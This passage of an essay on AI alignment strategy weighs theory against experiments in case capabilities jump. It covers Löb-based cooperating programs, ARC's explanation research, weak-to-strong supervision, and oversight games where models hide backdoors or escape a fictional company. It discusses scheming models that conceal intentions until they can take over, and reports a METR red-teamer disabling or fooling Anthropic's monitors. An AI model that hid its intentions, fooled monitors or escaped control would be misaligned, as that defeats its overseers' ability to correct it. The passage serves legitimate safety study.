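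Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. The argument uses a theorem of Martin Löb's about standard systems for proving facts about whole numbers. Let □φ mean "φ has a proof in this system". By Löb's theorem, if the system can prove □φ → φ, it can prove φ. Now let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". If φ has a proof, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, and the system can verify this. The system can therefore prove □φ → φ, and so it can prove φ. Both programs find that proof and cooperate. FairBot also never cooperates with a program that betrays it, as long as the system proves only true statements about what the programs do.

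This holds for any two such programs, regardless of who wrote them or how capable they are at other things, but it is far from a usable safety method. FairBot searches through proofs of any length. Andrew Critch designed a version that limits proof length, but how high the limit must be is still an open problem. Levine also warns that AIs able to read each other's code could collude against the people they work for. One contributor whom the original paper cites for its main result has since said that agent foundations has little connection with the AIs companies are now developing.

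Critics add that the older work assumed an AI's decision-making would be separate from its picture of the world, and simple enough for people to understand. In a large language model, a single network mixes the two. This mismatch may not bother theorists who want results that hold for any kind of AI, but someone still has to connect the theory to existing systems.

In *Agent foundations* (2025), Alex Altair gives a historical reason to hope that theory can come first. Alan Turing worked out what computers could do before anyone had built a general-purpose one, and physicists worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before the machines existed. However, engineers could design computers to fit Turing's theory, whereas a theory of agency has to describe whatever training produces, unless it leads developers to build something else.

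### Methods designed for the worst case

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, expects today's machine-learning techniques to produce severe misalignment if developers scale them up far enough, and it is trying to have an alternative ready. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who came back to lead ARC that year, estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over.

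He worries that existing methods would all fail together. If very capable models learn to pursue whatever is rewarded in training, however developers set up the details of that training, every method that adjusts those details fails. Monitoring fails once people can't recognize a malicious action even when an AI assistant points it out. More work on such methods would then add little, so a plan that fails for different reasons can be valuable even if it will probably fail.

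ARC wants to find mechanistic explanations of neural networks, accounts of how a network computes its answers that are good enough to predict its behaviour without running it. Suppose a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. An adequate explanation would let developers predict the lies and train the model not to tell them. Christiano thinks it very likely that such explanations exist, since mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising computation they have studied. He thinks it more likely than not that finding one is much harder than training the network.

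ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest networks it has tried, one of which has only 432 parameters (adjustable numbers), while a frontier model may have trillions. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He estimates that its work over the next few years will cut the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for instance from 20% to 19.6%. He still thinks few other projects offer as good an opportunity. If he is right, a project with a low chance of success can still be a good use of effort.

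Christiano expects AI to change less between now and broadly superhuman systems than it did over the past ten years, and he is not planning for a jump. ARC's method could still suit some worlds with a jump, because ARC intends it to scale as well as training does, and it does not require practice on a series of intermediate systems. If the jump came from extra computing power, the search for an explanation could grow along with the model. But if it came from an AI learning by itself after training, an explanation of the AI's behaviour in training might miss the change.

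### MIRI's record

MIRI focused on agent foundations from 2013, then moved to new research directions in 2017. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the 2017 effort had "largely failed" and that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to continue. MIRI describes the 2017 directions as heavy on engineering, so this judgment doesn't necessarily apply to theoretical work. MIRI kept supporting agent foundations on a small scale, and Soares was still calling for more of it in 2022.

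MIRI's leaders later became less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-4 and its predecessor had impressed some of them more than they expected. They became more hopeful about politics, because the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than the leaders had predicted. In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its top priorities, ahead of research. It still thought policy was very unlikely to save humanity, but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to.

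This is weak evidence that theory is intractable, because very few people had tried it and MIRI's leaders mainly doubted that there was enough time. One dissenter at MIRI thought research was still the organization's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term, and wanted more of it to support regulation.

It may be better evidence about MIRI than about theoretical work in general. One commenter on MIRI's 2024 communications strategy complained that in twenty years MIRI had made no major prediction about AI that came true. Another recalled that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write a self-improving AI and had dismissed neural networks. If these critics are right, other theorists with different ideas might do better. But the criticism also weakens the case for preparing for a jump at all, since MIRI is one of the main sources of the forecast that one will happen.

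The change of strategy also does not show that only political options are useful. Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt so that people can first enhance human intelligence, for example by running detailed copies of human brains on computers, and leave alignment to the smarter minds that result. They still expect somebody to solve the technical problem, just not today's researchers working under time pressure.

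### Slowing or halting development

In jump worlds, a halt has an advantage over research because it doesn't require anyone to understand the systems that would have come after the jump. A simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith helps show why. He separates the technical facts that make alignment easy or hard (the "problem profile") from a civilization's competence at dealing with them, and the chance of avoiding failure depends on both. Competence depends mainly on "safety progress", which extends the range of AI capability that developers can handle safely, "risk evaluation", which lets them judge where that range ends, and "capability restraint", which keeps them within it.

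In a jump, capability could leave the safe range in a single step, and tests on earlier models might give no warning. Restraint could still work, but it would have to begin before the jump. The result might be what Carlsmith calls a "costly non-failure", in which humanity avoids losing control of AI but gives up some of the benefits of superintelligence.

MIRI wants the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In the meantime, it asks governments and developers to build an "off-switch", the international controls on computing power and the procedures they would need to stop dangerous AI development if they decided to. If capabilities jump, they may have to decide without the persuasive evidence a warning shot would provide, although experiments on current models might supply some of it.

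Soares thought in 2022 that global coordination couldn't be done, and argued that it wouldn't help enough anyway, because officials can't tell real solutions from bad ones and building an unaligned AGI gets cheaper every year. But by September 2026, according to Levine, a bill to ban superintelligence was before the UK House of Commons and legislators had announced another in the US Congress. The American bill had not become law by early December.

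A long halt still looks difficult. Christiano expects a successful effort to buy months or years, not decades, and thinks a four-year delay is less likely than not even with dramatic evidence of severe risk. He also doubts that people would use the time well, because urgent threats would occupy most of their attention. He wouldn't bet on learning how to fix alignment methods by watching them fail, so he wants researchers to do as much thinking as possible beforehand. On this view, a halt and theoretical research make each other more useful.

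The cause of the jump matters too. Governments can look for chips and data centres if the jump takes an enormous amount of computing power, but they may have nothing to look for if it takes only a new idea. Carlsmith imagines an extreme case in which a breakthrough lets anyone turn an old iPhone into a misaligned superintelligence that could easily take over the world. Preventing that might require a highly coercive and centralized world government, which would bring dangers of its own.

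He uses this case to argue that robustness to the worst case may be a poor target for additional effort. Researchers who insist on provably safe AI may likewise neglect ordinary measures that would make AI safer. But he also finds it "disturbingly plausible" that alignment is extremely hard, and he objects to the many approaches that imply "if the problem is hard, then our plan is to die".

Both of his points can be right, because very hard worlds differ. Preparing for the iPhone scenario may be hopeless, but governments could prevent a jump that needs a huge data centre. The argument from tractability fails if it depends on all jump worlds being like the iPhone scenario. It also omits a campaign for an off-switch, which could be more valuable than either experiments or theory.

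### Whether AI has made theory cheaper

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had not expected a solution before 2050, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. In October, OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how closely computers can approximate the best answer to many optimization problems.

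If the estimate that agent foundations needs a century of human work rests mainly on the difficulty of its proofs, it is now far too long. AI contributed more than routine labour to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge chose the approach and guided Claude to the right setting, and Claude then "far outpaced" him and came up with key ideas.

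However, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* explains that Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, and people must check that it is the statement they care about. That is manageable for a famous conjecture like the Riemann hypothesis, which already has an agreed statement. But nobody has an agreed mathematical statement of "this AI will not turn against us", and a flawless proof of the wrong statement could make developers confident in a dangerous system.

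Levine gives a small example of the same problem, in which a mathematician asks an AI tool to prove an inequality and it returns a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. The error is in how somebody defined the task, so making the tool better at proving things would not fix it. Levine treats the meaning of an AI's "goals" and "beliefs" as an unsolved mathematical problem in its own right.

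ARC would face this difficulty even if its explanations worked perfectly. Christiano imagines asking an explanation-based tool how likely an incident would be to look horribly wrong if he investigated it. That probability should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over, but it might not if the model could take over in a way that no investigation would reveal. Developers would need a better question, and Christiano says finding one takes philosophical work.

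Sometimes finding the right definition is most of the achievement. Logical induction, for example, is theorists' answer to how an AI should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or disproved. It treats each statement as a stock with a price and requires that no trader who computes reasonably fast and takes limited risks can make unlimited profit from the prices. Someone had to see that this was the right requirement before there was a theorem to prove. AI could help theorists discard bad definitions sooner by quickly working out what each one implies, but they would still have to recognize a bad implication when they saw it.

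Agent foundations is also supposed to produce understanding. Tao said mathematicians had learned almost nothing from the Riemann proof, according to The New Indian Express. This may change as they study it. But a theory of agency that nobody understood would be of little use to people trying to decide what to build.

There is little direct evidence on how useful AI is for agent foundations research. In a 2026 discussion, *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a researcher who works with the theorist David Lorell reported that Lorell tries to hand tasks to language models at least once a day. The models are good at finding known facts and can occasionally complete a proof that is technically dense but conceptually simple. For anything novel, the researcher found them "almost always useless", because they string together relevant-sounding words that make no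 sense. The two were still testing the newest models, which were better at what earlier ones already did fairly well. More encouragingly, Levine describes a project by Duclaux and colleagues that has formalized the theory of programs like FairBot in Lean and includes an automated system that writes the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs. AI should do well at this sort of work because the theory already had precise definitions.

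A post on Anthropic's alignment blog makes the same division. It recommends automating work on failures that have public benchmarks, such as deception, because researchers can measure success. It contrasts this work with tasks such as eliciting latent knowledge, where people may not notice an automated researcher's mistakes.

So AI may be raising experimenters' productivity faster than theorists'. In the illustrative example, theory overtook empirical work once theory's effect in jump worlds rose from 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, and AI could produce that rise by making theorists 50% more productive. But this would change the ranking only if experimenters gained much less. Lorell's colleague found the models nearly useless for new theory but said they had dramatically sped up the pair's coding.

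## How much of what is learned now would survive a jump

In the illustrative example, a unit of empirical work adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance of success in a jump world. That figure includes benefits that need no transfer, such as trained people, but is otherwise a guess about direct transfer, meaning how often a technique or finding from current models still holds for much more capable ones. If the figure were 0.1, the break-even chance of a jump would rise from 86% to 90%. If it were 0.2, empirical work would do as much good as theory even in a jump world, so it would be the better choice overall as long as gradual progress had any chance of happening.

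### Where training and supervision run out

Training shapes how a model behaves in situations like those it was trained on, but a more capable model can end up in new kinds of situations. For example, rewarding a model for honest work on tasks that last up to a week doesn't determine how it will behave once it can carry out a ten-year plan.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind takes some comfort from this gap. In a 2026 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he said that developers might do reinforcement learning on tasks of a week or a month at most. A model that learned to cheat in such training would by default try to collect reward within that time, which wouldn't require taking over the world. He concedes that short-term cheating could generalize into long-term ambition. The gap also creates a risk, because training on short tasks doesn't teach a model long-term restraint.

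None of this requires a jump, since models gain new abilities all the time. If progress is gradual, developers can add longer tasks to the training as models begin to manage them. After a jump, many new abilities would arrive together, and developers would first test the old training on a system that already had all of them.

Training on people's ratings also stops working when people can't tell good answers from bad ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, which human reviewers could not reliably judge safe or dangerous. Programs can check some kinds of output, such as formal proofs, but not whether a business plan is honest.

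Gradual progress causes this problem too. How bad it gets depends on whether help for the reviewers improves as fast as the work they review. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticize but also became better critics. A jump would upset that balance because the only critics people had reason to trust would predate it.

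### Good behaviour that depends on weakness

A misaligned AI that understands its situation might behave well until it has enough power to get away with behaving badly. Shah accepts that this is a real difficulty. However smoothly capability rises, AIs at some point become strong enough to take over, and techniques that work before that point have to keep working after it, even if the AI knows where it lies. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument central to their 2025 book about superintelligence. People can correct an AI that turns out badly only before it is able to take over.

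Shah nevertheless expects people to see many of the underlying problems in advance, such as the difficulty of overseeing very capable systems and the need for interpretability. He thinks researchers can make progress on both now. But he first worried about AIs whose arguments people struggle to follow and whose reasoning is alien to them, and he says current systems are basically not like that. He therefore treats the good behavior of current models, and the success of alignment methods on them, as weak evidence about later ones. His position is consistent, but it leaves researchers with the awkward job of studying artificial versions of a problem that has not fully arrived.

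Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, expects more warning. In a story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, an AI becomes dangerous during a 16-hour run on 200,000 chips. Barak doesn't believe that an alignment technique will work one day and fail completely after a run like that. He thinks a model's tendency to pursue its own goals covertly would change gradually from one generation to the next, so people would notice it in the laboratory or in real accidents long before an AI could kill everyone. But he also thinks that current methods will not scale, and that if developers fail, they will fail many times, with the damage growing each time.

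Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use untrustworthy AIs safely, described how this could go wrong even if progress is smooth. Suppose that every scheming AI above some capability level X can hide its intentions, and that AIs can take over at a much higher level Y. Researchers can then study only schemers below X, but their methods have to work up to Y. The schemers they catch may also differ in important ways from the ones they miss. Just below X, a method that seems to remove scheming may only make the AI slightly better at concealing it. Barak agreed that scheming is among the hardest things to study, but still expected useful insights from current and upcoming models, even if the insight is that the problem is getting worse.

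In Greenblatt's scenario, a jump from below X to above Y does less extra harm than one might think. Gradual progress would supply plenty of models between the two levels, but they would help only if some of them visibly misbehaved, and all of them would look fine.

Barak's optimism also depends on dangerous tendencies changing smoothly, and Shah doubts that they will. Shah expects capability to rise smoothly, but he thinks a model could be much more "evil" than its predecessor because its character depends on the details of the last stages of training, where small changes can have big effects. Alignment could therefore change suddenly without any jump in capability, and developers could not predict the change from tests on the previous model.

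### A different kind of mind

Findings may also fail to transfer if a new training method produces a different kind of system. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn the way the brain does, compares language models with MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind program that learned board games and video games by trial and error. He considers the two "wildly different from an alignment perspective". A language model learns much of its behaviour by imitating human writing, so it starts out with fairly human habits. MuZero does whatever has led to reward, and nothing in its training makes it act like a person. If the most dangerous AIs learn more like MuZero, much of what researchers know about language models' habits will not apply to them.

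Some current advice clearly depends on models learning by imitating human writing. Shah recalls that two or three years before the interview, people liked the idea of adding alignment research to the text that models learn from, so that the models would be better at helping with it. The prevailing opinion is now closer to the opposite, and developers would rather filter that research out, partly because a model might pick up the persona of a malicious AI from it, and partly because a misaligned model could use it to get around safeguards. The worry about personas would hardly apply to a system that never learned from human writing. Even without a change of method, the advice reversed within a few years of fairly steady progress.

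Greenblatt agrees that systems like MuZero and language models can be very different for alignment purposes, but he expects many or most of the techniques he thinks about to carry over. His examples are reinforcement learning from human feedback, interpretability, and control, which means safeguards designed to hold even if an AI tries to get around them. He also expects weak versions of any new kind of AI to come before strong ones, perhaps with a language model as one component. By his account, the field's move from systems like MuZero to language models caused no large break in benchmark trends, so the kind of AI can change without a sudden jump in capabilities.

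History supports Greenblatt on one of his examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paul Christiano and colleagues demonstrated it in 2017 on video games and simulated robots, and developers later used it on chatbots, a completely different kind of system. But being able to apply a technique to a new system doesn't mean it will make that system safe. People could see whether a simulated robot had done a backflip, but they often can't tell whether a chatbot's answer is true. Byrnes and Greenblatt may therefore disagree less than they appear to, since Greenblatt's examples are mostly methods and Byrnes mostly worries about the problems those methods would have to handle.

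Shah's case for monitoring a model's written reasoning depends heavily on the model's design. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, information passes through a fixed number of layers and can't return to an earlier layer except through the text that the model writes. The model therefore has to do some of its reasoning in text when a problem needs a long chain of steps. The design also runs efficiently on AI chips, which are good at doing many calculations at once and bad at doing them one after another. Shah's median estimate was that monitoring would remain useful for another four or five years, though he limits the argument to transformers and similar designs. However, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

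Barak argues for worrying less about a change of method. If superintelligence needs a completely different approach, he says, people should expect it later and regard the current kind of AI as less risky. One of his critics replied that scaling up current methods and switching to new ones might both lead to superintelligence, and that a new method could appear at any time. That seems right, so waiting for the new method to appear before studying it could leave very little time.

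### Weak models supervising strong ones

Nobody can yet run an experiment in which people supervise a broadly superhuman AI, so researchers let a weak model supervise a strong one. In their 2023 experiments at OpenAI, Burns and colleagues first trained a small model on correct answers. They had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers. They then calculated how much of the performance gap the larger model had recovered:

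gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Here "student" is the accuracy of the large model trained on the weak labels, and "ceiling" is its accuracy when trained on correct answers. A score of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and a score of 1 means the supervisor's mistakes did not lower its accuracy.

When a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two. It recovered nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues changed the training to reinforce GPT-4's confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels. On reward modelling, where the model predicts which chatbot answers people prefer, the stronger model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. This is the task closest to real alignment training.

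On chess puzzles, the smallest supervisors produced almost no gain. Going up in stages, with each model supervising a slightly larger one, improved the results. In preliminary tests, the same approach helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. So if a jump removed the intermediate models, developers would lose a lot on some tasks and very little on others.

The computing power behind the models in these experiments varied by a factor of about ten million, far more than the difference between one commercial model and its successor. In size, that gap is as large as many imaginable jumps. But the models shared a general architecture and learned from the same text, so the experiments tested the effects of making a system much bigger but not of changing to a different kind of system.

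Burns and colleagues give two further reasons why their results may be too optimistic. The strong models had probably seen many of the tasks in human writing, but nobody will have written down what a superhuman AI knows. Future AIs will also be very good at predicting what people would say, including their errors, so they could learn to repeat their human supervisors' mistakes. The strong models in the experiment had no such practice at imitating the small models that supervised them.

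Later work suggests that the effect is real but fragile. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements when a 7-billion-parameter model learned from another of the same size than when it learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments in which adding more examples from the weak model eventually eliminated the benefit, even when the gap between the two models was large. This fits Burns and colleagues' warning that a student with unlimited weak labels should end up copying its supervisor perfectly. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) has the strong model select when to use weak labels, which worked in all the experiments. The paper notes that its models differed only in size, while future strong models may also differ in reasoning and planning.

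Theory also suggests that weak-to-strong generalization depends on how the student was trained. According to *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the student can outdo its supervisor only if, among other conditions, its pretraining data already contained a detectable signal about the task. The supervisor brings out what the student learned in pretraining. An AI that learned mainly from reward, as Byrnes imagines, might lack human concepts to bring out.

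In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave the problem to AI agents (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). A model with half a billion parameters supervised one with 4 billion on judging chat answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents working in parallel recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding questions, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code.

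Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method had recovered 78% of the gap between the small models, but it improved Sonnet 4's score by only half a point, which could have been noise. It didn't carry over even though no jump separated these models. The researchers suspect that they didn't draw out the larger model's knowledge well enough. They also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

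### Catching a stronger system

Other experiments measure whether a weaker AI can catch a stronger one that is working against it. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which one model oversees and another tries to defeat it. In one game, a model hides a backdoor in a program and the overseer looks for it. In another, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company. The third is a debate in front of a judge, and the fourth is Mafia, a party game about spotting a liar.

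The researchers measured general ability with Elo ratings, the chess system in which a player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games out of eleven. At a gap of 400 points, they estimate that oversight would succeed 9.4% of the time in the escape game, 10.0% in the backdoor game, 13.5% in Mafia and 51.7% in debate, where a judge who guessed would be right half the time. However, their models' ratings ran only from 1103 to 1377, so no two were 400 points apart. The estimates come from extending fitted lines beyond the data, and those lines might not hold if capabilities jump.

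More capable models wrote more working backdoors, but these were no harder to spot than the working backdoors of weaker models, which is more encouraging than the headline figures. If deception improves more slowly than general ability, overseers have more margin for error than the size of the gap suggests. However, the backdoors were simple and often obvious to people.

Engels and colleagues also worked out what happens if each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. In the simplest case, skill at the game rises point for point with general ability on both sides. Write *g* for the total gap, *n* for the number of equal steps, and *A* for the overseer's advantage over an equally capable opponent. The chance that every step succeeds is then

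*p* = [1 + 10^((*g*/*n* − *A*)/400)]^(−*n*)

With invented values of *g* = 1,200 and *A* = 800, a single step across the whole gap succeeds 9% of the time, while six steps of 200 points all succeed 83% of the time. If the developer completes one of those steps and capability then jumps the remaining 1,000 points, the chance of success falls to 23%. The systems have not changed in kind and the overseers are as good as before, so the whole loss comes from the missing intermediate models.

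The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that a system that passes one check is fit to perform the next. If Greenblatt is right about schemers that hide successfully, that assumption fails, and extra steps could pass control to an untrustworthy AI. In games that favour the system being overseen, extra steps don't seem to help.

Weak models may also be poor stand-ins for people. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that debate helped when a weak AI, assisted by a critic, judged a stronger model's answers. But *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) kept the debater the same, varied the judge, and found that debate helped people but not weaker models. In this case, testing with weak models made debate look less useful than it was for people. Practical experience can't settle the matter yet, since according to *Comprehension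 Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier developer using such oversight protocols in production.

### Which findings are likeliest to last

A training recipe has a better chance of surviving than a fix to one particular model, because developers can run the recipe again on the next system. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten problems, including deception, flattery and power seeking. AI agents searched for training methods that reduced each problem in models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The best methods still worked when re-run on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, several of which came from a different developer. For instance, a method for reducing power seeking transferred from one of Meta's Llama models to one of Microsoft's Phi models.

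Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is useful evidence about the next model in a series, but the two models were only two points apart on a capability index (156 and 158). Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Their approach also needs a benchmark for each problem, and a jump could bring problems that nobody has thought to measure.

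General facts about how training works are more likely to survive a jump than recipes, because they depend on fewer details of the system. For example, a model that learns from its own attempts can reinforce only behaviour that it already produces at least occasionally. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) uses this to explain an experiment in which models could earn reward by exploiting people. Models with 7 billion parameters and no safety training learned to exploit people, while some safety-trained chat models of the same size did it little or not at all. In other environments, safety training had the opposite effect. The benefit of safety training is therefore unreliable even among current models, but the principle behind it should hold for any system that learns by trial and error, including one like MuZero.

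Two findings from *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) also look fairly general. Training a model on the reason for a behaviour as well as the behaviour itself improved generalization, both in alignment training and in very simple models. Harmless later training could erase a behaviour trained into a model while leaving the model's abilities intact. The second finding may be more useful after a jump, because it gives developers a reason to test for good behaviour again after unrelated training, whatever the new system is like.

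Evidence that oversight fails tends to transfer better than evidence that it works. If oversight already fails when the model is slightly more capable than its supervisor, developers have good reason not to rely on it when the gap is large. Success across a small gap is much weaker evidence about a large one. There are exceptions, since larger students in the experiments by Burns and colleagues copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did.

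On this evidence, 0.05 points looks too high for a fix that works on one model and may be too low for research into how training generalizes. An experimenter who expects a jump can improve the odds that a result will survive it by checking whether the result holds across systems that differ in kind as well as size. In a small test along these lines, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise newer vision models trained on unlabeled pictures. The newer models again did significantly better than AlexNet.

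## Tools, institutions and trained people

Even if a jump in capabilities made every existing alignment technique useless, people would still have the software they had written for testing models, the organizations that run the tests, and researchers who know how to experiment on neural networks. Someone who expects such a jump can therefore still count these as benefits of empirical work.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thinks superintelligent AI poses problems that no alignment technique proposed so far can fix, and that even all the techniques together might fail without a good deal of luck. He still favours working out the practical details, partly because the "organizational and individual capabilities" people gain along the way would help them do better research later. He doesn't know exactly what that research will involve, but he expects machine-learning experiments, arguments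 about strategy in shared documents, and large teams that coordinate well.

He also expects that even a brilliant theoretical scheme would need ingredients such as interpretability tools. He admits this could be wrong, because a later scheme might solve all the smaller problems at once and make the earlier work on them pointless, as deep learning did to a lot of older computer-vision research.

Shlegeris warns against working only for the sake of learning, because he thinks people learn much more when they are really trying to do something useful. This is a problem for researchers who don't expect their results to apply directly after a jump in capabilities, since their experiments would then be little more than exercises. But if an experiment could be directly useful should capabilities grow gradually, the researcher has a real goal to pursue, and keeps what they learned if a jump comes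 instead.

### Cotra's case and MIRI's comments

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, argued for aligning "narrowly superhuman" models, meaning models that could outperform at least some people at a particular task if someone could get them to use their full ability. Her example was OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, which had learned a lot about medicine but tended to answer health questions like a random internet user. Cotra proposed "sandwiching" experiments, in which researchers pick a task the model does better than one group of people but worse than another, then look for ways to help the weaker group train the model as well as the experts could. For example, people who can't program might supervise a coding model.

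Cotra hoped such work would produce practical know-how, such as how to choose raters and combine their judgments, and platforms that make feedback easy to collect. It would also give people more helpful AI assistants in the run-up to superintelligence, and it might lead to a long-term solution. She conceded that it might not address an AI that behaves well until it has power, although she expected milder cases to appear first. A sudden jump in capabilities could skip those cases. But Cotra pointed out that this objection applies mostly to the hope of a long-term solution, and that the know-how and assistants would still matter.

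MIRI published comments on Cotra's draft by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, then a MIRI researcher. Yudkowsky agreed that it would be good to get practice and meet serious problems early, though he worried about how low humanity's chances of success were. He was more hopeful about finding where GPT-3 stores its medical knowledge than about shaping its answers from outside. He also warned that a method tested on weak models may depend on conditions that no longer hold once an AI can model human psychology in detail, and he wanted researchers to list those conditions. Cotra had expected MIRI to consider the work unpromising or harmful. With Yudkowsky's approval, she changed her description of his view to "cautious relative optimism" compared with other work outside MIRI.

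Hubinger was less convinced that know-how and better assistants were reasons to do the work, because he thought both would probably arrive anyway. He also feared that researchers trying to build something useful would spend most of their time engineering for one application and learn little about alignment. Cotra answered that usefulness was only a sign that researchers had picked a hard enough problem, and that they should skip the polishing a product needs. Hubinger's worry about engineering matters more if a jump is coming, because a tool built for one task on one model is unlikely to be useful afterwards.

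### Tools

A good test of any indirect benefit is whether it would still be useful the week after a jump, which depends on how much time people have to respond. A developer might finish a training run, find the new model far ahead of its predecessor, and keep it isolated for several weeks while people study it. Or the model might escape or gain control before anyone knows that a jump has happened. In that case, only safeguards that are already running would help, such as a monitor or a well-secured network.

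Inspect, a framework the UK AI Security Institute released in 2024, lets researchers set up repeatable tests of AI models, score the results and keep detailed logs. A companion collection contains more than 200 ready-made evaluations that run on any model. Apollo Research, which also evaluates models, dropped its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. METR built its Hawk platform on Inspect. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions that METR has released Hawk for others to use, including at least one government unit.

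Petri tests how a model behaves by having one AI, the auditor, put it through simulated situations and another AI, the judge, score the transcripts for signs of misalignment. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a trial on 14 frontier models that started from 111 instructions and brought out deception and attempts to subvert oversight. Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AISI relies on it heavily to find out whether models are inclined to sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, to keep it independent of any AI company.

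In the week after a jump, testers could quickly connect the new model to either tool, but the tests might not reveal much. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that tests whether an AI can break in, and expected it to stay difficult for some time. According to RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026), AI solved it the first time AISI used it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and nobody was defending the network, so the models might still fail against a well-defended company. But the result shows that a test can become too easy within a generation or so of models. If a jump left people only three weeks, they wouldn't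 have time to build another Zero Energy by hand.

A capable model may recognize when its behaviour is being tested. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced measures to make this less likely, and an add-on to the third version runs tests with the instructions and surrounding software that a model has in real use. A much more capable model would presumably be better at noticing whatever still looked artificial, so testers could learn a lot from catching it misbehaving but very little from seeing it behave well.

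Zero Energy also shows how containment can fail, and containment is the kind of tool that matters most when there is no time to react. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review the network's security design, but a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services directly. AISI had intended them to break into the outer machines first. People who build a secure environment for a model after a jump in capabilities could make a similar mistake, and the model might find it before they do.

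### Institutions

Outside testing of frontier models had barely begun in 2022. The British and American governments set up their testing institutes the following year. The Alignment Research Center hired Beth Barnes in 2022 and began exploratory work on independent evaluations, and this project later became METR, according to Pulse Augur's *ARC Evals is now METR*. When the group tested early versions of GPT-4, it did not have the final version and could not fine-tune the model, or train it further on examples the group chose. If the model failed a task, the testers could not easily tell whether it lacked the ability or just needed more training.

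METR had far more access than before when it wrote its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models, the models' raw written reasoning, and private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make it very hard to shut down.

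A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR thinks current models would find it very hard to do the same. If the monitors could have read the researcher's notes, they would have caught the plan almost immediately. Current models need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, though a successor might not.

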